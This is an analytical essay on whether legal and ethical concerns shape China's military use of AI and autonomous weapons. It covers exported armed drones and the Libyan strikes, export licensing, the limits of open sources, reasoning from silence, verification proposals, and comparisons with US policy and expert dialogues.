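Exported armed drones are the only Chinese designs in this section with a substantial combat record. The best known are the Wing Loong II, from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, and the CH-4, from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Both cost far less than Western models. In the Lieber Institute article, Mako writes that Chinese armed drones have reached more than a dozen conflict zones. He describes them as mainly remotely piloted aircraft, with automation limited to navigation, flight control and basic help with targeting. A person at a ground station decides when to fire.

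Strikes in Libya show how little human control can guarantee. In November 2019 a strike on a biscuit factory south of Tripoli killed eight civilians. Human Rights Watch attributed it to a Wing Loong II drone operated by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and found no evidence of a military target at the factory. On 4 January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli. A BBC investigation concluded that the missile was Chinese-made and was fired from a Wing Loong II, also operated by the UAE. UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya also linked the Wing Loong II drones there to the UAE.

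These drones had a human in the loop, but the people at the factory still died. The crew may have had bad intelligence or not looked carefully enough. In either case, the fault lay in human decisions, and requiring human approval could not correct them.

The Libyan cases provide little evidence about the PLA, because foreign crews flew the missions under foreign orders and rules. Chinese engineers decided what the aircraft could do, and Chinese officials decided who could buy it, so the cases are mainly evidence about the manufacturers and the state. The PLA Air Force flies its own version of the Wing Loong II, the GJ-2. We can infer that its crews are also able to control each shot, but not how they would treat a possible target such as a factory.

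### What an export licence controls

According to the Lieber Institute article, a seller needs the certificates naming the buyer and the intended use, as well as approval from both the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission. The PLA's commanders therefore share responsibility for these sales, even though their troops don't fly the drones.

The Emirates are a recognized government and an ordinary arms customer, so a licensing official checking the buyer's identity would have had no obvious reason to object. The problem arose later, when the drones appeared over a country under a UN arms embargo. At that stage, a certificate can restrain the buyer only if the seller is willing to respond to a breach, for example by stopping deliveries of missiles and spare parts. Local production would weaken that leverage, and Kania reported that by 2020 the maker of the CH-4 had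 opened factories for it in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia.

Mako also asks, without claiming to settle it, whether an exporting state is responsible when a weapon has poor safeguards and its misuse is easy to foresee. If a pilot gives an unlawful order, the pilot and the commander would usually be at fault. But as the software does more, the outcome depends more on choices that engineers made in China, and it becomes harder to hold only the buyer responsible.

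### Did China sell autonomous drones?

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. He did not name a model, but Kania thought he probably meant one made by the Chinese company Ziyan. The warning was embarrassing for China, whose delegation had told the UN a month earlier that a treaty was necessary to prevent automated killing by machines.

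Esper's statement is decent evidence of how the drones were marketed but weak evidence of what they could do. Many later accounts leave out the word "advertised". A company may advertise full autonomy because its drone can choose and attack targets, or because it can take off, follow a route and return without a pilot. Even if the drone could attack by itself, a buyer might never use that mode.

Mako assessed in June 2026 that the armed drones China had exported were not fully autonomous. He was writing about the whole trade and did not test Ziyan's products, so his assessment doesn't prove Esper wrong. But the claim that China has sold drones that pick and kill targets on their own remains unsupported.

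Mako sees little reason to expect restraint from Beijing when it has more autonomous weapons to sell. The wolves are an early test, and the evidence so far is slightly encouraging. A state media article about selling them said that a human must give permission to fire, which suggests that the seller expects buyers to like this requirement, or at least not to mind it. A foreign army that had trouble with jamming might ask for a version that can fire without permission, and the company's response would show whether it is willing to drop the requirement for a customer.

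### Why a person still fires

A Wing Loong II leaves the judgement about each strike to a remote pilot, who can wait for a bus to pass or call off the attack. Critics can argue that such designs ignore the law, and Mako's verdict on China's arms industry rests partly on its exported drones. A reasonable reply is that the pilot is a protection, so a designer who relies on one hasn't ignored the law. Many Western drones also leave strike decisions to a pilot.

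The reply shows that these drones can be used lawfully, but it doesn't explain why their designers kept a pilot. When the Wing Loong II and the CH-4 were developed, software could not reliably identify a legitimate target from the air, so even a company with no concern for civilians would have had a person fire the weapons. For these older designs, technical limits explain the human role just as well as legal concern does.

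Newer weapons should be a better test of the two explanations, because their makers claim that the software can now find targets. Atlas supports the technical explanation. As soon as its developers thought the software could identify a vehicle, they advertised "autonomous" identification and strike, and they hope to do without the radio link. The wolves support the other explanation, since they reportedly can lock on to a target but still have to wait before firing. However, the wolves fight beside friendly infantry and Atlas doesn't, so the difference could come from fear of hitting friendly troops. The two makers may also just have stressed different things in their marketing.

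A visitor to Zhuhai could ask the people selling the robot wolf what it does if the link fails after it has locked on to a target. If it holds fire, the visitor could then ask whether the buyer can change that setting and whether the PLA's version has the same one. If the PLA's version holds fire even when no friendly troops are near and waiting could mean losing the target, that would be much harder to explain by distrust or salesmanship. The same would be true of an Atlas swarm that turned back when it lost contact with its operator.

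## How far open sources allow a judgement

Outsiders have no way to check most open evidence about the PLA's use of AI. Someone selling robot wolves at Zhuhai, for example, might answer every question honestly, but a visitor couldn't verify the answers. The PLA or a Chinese company chooses what to release, foreigners translate it, and many of the people who interpret it work for governments that might one day fight China. Errors can enter at each step, and more documents of the same kind won't remove them.

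### Secrecy and display

The PLA has its own reasons for what it shows the public. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025), a contractor's study, traces the Chinese defence ministry's website to a news site affiliated with *PLA Daily*. A 2009 Chinese article based on an interview with one of the news site's editors explained how foreign militaries use their websites to build morale, win public support and attract recruits. A ministry with these aims, which are ordinary for a military website, has no reason to publish a failed test.

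The missing material could be evidence for or against restraint, because outsiders are unlikely to see either the PLA's best examples of it or its worst failures. If an armed drone attacked the wrong vehicle in a trial, the PLA would probably hide it. But it would probably also hide a trial after which lawyers made the engineers remove an automatic firing mode, because an enemy could use the fact that the drone can't fire when its radio is jammed.

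What open sources show depends on their intended audience. State television presented the Atlas swarm's "autonomous strike" as a technical triumph, while the article promoting robot wolves to foreign buyers stressed that the robots wait for permission to fire. Someone who saw only the broadcast would get a very different idea of China's attitude to human control from someone who read only the article.

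### Sources that outsiders have lost

In 2023 foreign universities lost access to parts of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large database of Chinese journals and yearbooks. According to CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tank reports, including some by CSET, had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the restrictions. Researchers who publish revealing findings from an open Chinese source may therefore cause others to lose access to it. Some losses were temporary. The University of California's libraries regained access to the statistical yearbooks in March 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*.

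*The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris 2026) describes more lasting losses of military sources. The PLA cut off access to its air force and navy newspapers several years ago. The journal *China Military Science* also no longer seems to be available to the public, although Bloomberg's account of an August 2026 issue suggests that some outsiders can still get it. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests, exercises and unit capabilities.

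The most important gap in the open sources is in doctrine. According to Morris, the PLA's only authoritative textbook on running a campaign dates from 2006, before the PLA took up intelligentization. The Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations in November 2020 but has not released the full text. If the PLA has a general rule about when a machine may choose targets, it could well be in the unreleased text.

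Changes in access also make it risky to compare years. If researchers find fewer articles by military lawyers after February 2025 than before, the lawyers may have lost influence, or their articles may just be harder to access from abroad.

### Translation

Translation software has made Chinese military writing much easier to read, but some important words have more than one meaning. The word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapon", 自主, can also mean "independent" or "home-grown". The Chinese text that Exovera quotes uses it in a phrase meaning "self-developed". The common phrase 自主可控 usually describes technology that China makes and controls itself. The software might translate it as "autonomous and controllable", and an analyst might read a preference for Chinese suppliers as a rule about human control of autonomous machines.

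Even a perfect translation doesn't show how much authority a text has. Morris argues that human analysts are still essential for distinguishing official guidance from an individual author's speculation. Confusing the two is a particular problem for arguments about motive, because one officer's essay on the ethics of drones can look like PLA policy when translated into smooth English.

### Who pays for the research and who reads it

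Much of the best research on the PLA is written for readers in Washington. Probasco and colleagues use their findings to recommend that the United States invest in deceiving Chinese sensors and reform how it buys weapons. McFaul and Bresnick use PLA tenders to argue for limits on China's access to American computing power, though they acknowledge that their open-source data gives them limited visibility. NIDS belongs to Japan's defence ministry. Morris lists five American military colleges with research centres that study the PLA, and wants the US government to pay for public translations, as it did during the Cold War.

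None of this makes the findings false. CSET also published the study of Chinese officers' doubts about AI, which makes the PLA look less formidable. The stronger effect is probably on which questions researchers ask. An American planner who has to protect ships needs to know whether Chinese software can find them more than how many tenders mention civilians. Honest researchers can therefore publish far more about what the PLA can do than about what it refuses to do.

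A lack of information can also make people assume the worst. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), Tessa Baker of CSET warned that losing access to Chinese data could lead to exaggerated views of China's capabilities, based on "hearsay and anecdotes". Similarly, Morris has seen war game teammates playing China often propose attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians early in a conflict, or using nuclear weapons first, although Chinese doctrine and past conduct suggest a more calculated approach to escalation.

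Claims from people with the opposite incentives need the same checking. Campaigners who want a treaty have a reason to describe China as persuadable, and scholars who need visas and interviews have a reason to be polite about it.

### What silence proves

The earlier calculation about legal reviews offers a general method for judging silence. In a hypothetical group of 200 countries as secretive as China, half carry out real legal reviews of AI weapons and half do not. The 100 countries without reviews publish nothing about them. If 90% of the countries with reviews also publish nothing, 190 countries are silent, and 90 of those have reviews. A country's silence therefore lowers the probability that it has real reviews from 50% to only about 47%.

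Now suppose that only 60% of the countries with reviews would leave no trace. There would then be 160 silent countries, 60 of them with reviews, and the probability that a silent country has reviews would fall to about 38%. That is a noticeable drop, but far from proof that it has none. Silence is evidence against reviews only to the extent that we would expect reviews to leave a trace.

The conclusion also depends on what a reader believed beforehand. At the 90% rate, someone who began 80% sure that the reviews exist would end at 78%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 18%. They would disagree almost as much as before, so a critic and a defender of China can both take the same empty record as support for their view.

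Outsiders have found no Chinese review office, no course combining the law with AI and no tender requiring approval of attacks, among other gaps. These gaps aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a single habit of secrecy could produce all of them. Suppose there were five gaps, and a PLA that took the law seriously had a 90% chance of leaving each one, while a PLA that didn't was certain to. If the gaps were independent, they would lower an initial 50% probability that the PLA takes the law seriously to about 37%. If secrecy produced them all, five gaps would be little more evidence than one, and the probability would stay closer to 47%.

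The same reasoning applies to reassuring statements. Suppose a PLA that cared about the law had a 95% chance of praising human control in public, and one that didn't care had a 90% chance. Hearing the praise would raise an initial 50% estimate that the PLA cares to only about 51%. All these percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. But anyone who draws a strong conclusion from silence or from a speech is implicitly assuming a much larger difference between the two chances, and should state the numbers they are assuming.

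### Why a captured weapon might not settle it

If a PLA robot wolf broke down near the Indian border, Indian engineers could take it apart, look for a radio receiver and identify its processor. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone with no apparent way to receive commands probably operated by itself, and that one without a specialized AI chip probably lacks autonomous capabilities. The point about the receiver is convincing, but the one about the chip is weaker under the ICRC's broad definition of autonomous weapons, because a weapon that homes in on radar signals can select a target with much simpler electronics.

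The wolf would probably have both a receiver and a capable processor, so its hardware would not show whether it attacks autonomously or under remote control. Kallenborn notes that autonomous attack might be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. The engineers could read the software if they got past its encryption, but they would learn only how that wolf worked on that day.

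Inspectors invited to a PLA base would face a similar problem. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) points out that armed forces would see an inspection of their software as much too intrusive, and could quickly upload a different version after the inspectors left. He considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself. ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars who campaign against such weapons, reached the same conclusion.

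CSET's *AI Verification* is more hopeful. It proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. This would reveal fewer secrets, so a government might be more willing to allow it. But someone could change those parts afterwards, so inspectors would need to return or have a way to detect changes.

The software also doesn't contain the unit's orders, so two PLA brigades with identical wolves could have opposite rules about automatic firing. Even if an inspector confirms that a weapon always needs approval, the operator may have very little control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent only about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender before authorizing a strike.

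It may be easier to check after an attack whether a weapon acted autonomously. Observers could suspect autonomy if a weapon reacted faster than any person could, or if a swarm adapted to events while attacking in more separate groups than its operators could plausibly control. But aircraft on programmed routes can look much the same from a distance, so Kallenborn suggests combining such clues with evidence from wrecks and intercepted orders.

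Altmann and Mark Gubrud propose a more reliable method. The weapon and its control station would record each attack, including what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the time of every command. A computer would convert each record into a short code, called a cryptographic hash. If anyone changed the record, it would produce a different code. An international body would collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the battle. Months later, it would request some of the full records and check that they still produced the same codes.

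Such records would be far better than anything outsiders now have on the PLA. They would show whether an operator looked at a target for 20 seconds or for two, but not why the PLA required an operator. Altmann thinks the technology is manageable and the main obstacle is political will. He suggests states could try the idea before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

### The United States as a control case

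Looking for the same evidence about the United States helps show which gaps in the Chinese record are unusual. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is available online and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires training that covers a weapon's limits in realistic conditions, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

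Outsiders also know how the Pentagon can bypass part of its own process. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior officials' review "in cases of urgent military need". A law summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and describing the weapon.

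Changes to the policy are visible too. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would require ways to stop an autonomous weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of these weapons.

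Much remains hidden, however. The Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. At the UN talks in March 2026, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which is at least as vague as anything in China's papers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials declined for months that year to say whether they had approved any autonomous weapon under the revised directive. An earlier Pentagon statement indicated that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon met the criteria for review or that any that did had received a waiver.

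These American sources don't identify a weapon that reviewers rejected for legal reasons either, so failing to find one in China is almost no evidence that the PLA ignores the law. The lack of a published Chinese policy is stronger evidence. But the PLA is generally secretive, so if it had a real policy, the chance of finding no trace of it would probably be between the 60% and 90% in the worked example.

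The comparison also shows how little we can learn from a published rule about how it is applied. Outsiders can name the officials who must approve an American autonomous weapon, but can't tell how carefully those officials review it. If the PLA published a similar directive, we should treat it with the same caution.

### What conversations with Chinese experts have added

Foreigners can also ask Chinese experts directly. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants found early on that they needed shared definitions to understand each other's positions precisely (Brookings, 2025). Each team therefore wrote its own list of terms, according to the *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* from Brookings.

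By October 2025, the Chinese and American experts still had no glossary that both sides accepted. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the Chinese side had begun to explain "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the American terms left the concept out. This counts slightly in China's favour, since people who only want a convenient slogan have little reason to make it precise. But the dialogue was unofficial, and the Chinese experts' definition doesn't bind the PLA.

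In September 2026 Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out proposals from an American, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese scholar, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he also called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

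Jiang, a Chinese scholar, said publicly that a promise of human control means little until both sides define it. This concern is useful because it applies to China as much as to the United States. But Jiang works at a civilian university, and neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. The exchange shows what one well-informed Chinese expert thinks the rules should be, but not which rules PLA crews follow now.

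PLA officers have been less forthcoming. An American researcher who had discussed AI risks with retired Chinese military leaders wrote in an article published by CNAS (2022) that neither side trusted the other. When Morris recently asked about doctrine at an unofficial meeting, the PLA participants suggested that no new edition of their main strategy textbook was coming, which was informative, but only about the textbook. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at Tsinghua on 30 June 2026 that China and the United States should lead in making rules for military AI. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones, but their knowledge of new weapons may be out of date.

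Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that official contact often yields little because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have settled on a response. During the 2023 balloon incident, for example, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. If Freeman is right, five PLA officers who give the same answer about human control may be repeating one approved answer, so we shouldn't count them as five independent witnesses.

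The official talks in 2026 are also limited as evidence. The foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI in China, according to AsiaOne, and its diplomats may not know what a drone crew's orders say. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures that reduced misunderstandings during the Cold War. The channel could still produce evidence unintentionally. If China used it to report that a PLA drone had malfunctioned, the Americans would learn something about how the drone worked and how quickly someone could stop it.

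### Observations that should change a fair judge's mind

Another pledge, parade or workshop for foreign officers should move a fair judge very little, because China would probably produce these whether or not legal concerns shaped its weapons. Some other observations would be much harder to explain away. These would support the view that legal or ethical concerns shape what the PLA does:

- A file or credible testimony shows that military lawyers delayed or changed an AI weapon, for a stated legal reason, when commanders wanted it as it was.
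- A PLA regulation tells crews to hold fire when the radio link fails, even at the cost of a valuable target, and gives protection of civilians as the reason.
- The PLA punishes a crew for approving strikes without checking for civilians, although the strikes hit their military targets.
- China lets a trusted intermediary hold the codes for attack records from an exercise, and the full records later match. This would mainly be evidence of human control, since the PLA might have other reasons for it.

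These would support the opposite view:

- An authentic manual or order tells crews to switch to automatic attack under jamming, with no limits on the area, the duration or the kinds of target.
- Developers of several different weapons testify that no lawyer examined their work, or that commanders overruled the lawyers without changing anything.
- In a war or a large exercise, PLA weapons select and attack many separate targets among civilian traffic, faster than their operators could have checked them, and the PLA praises the speed without investigating the mistakes.
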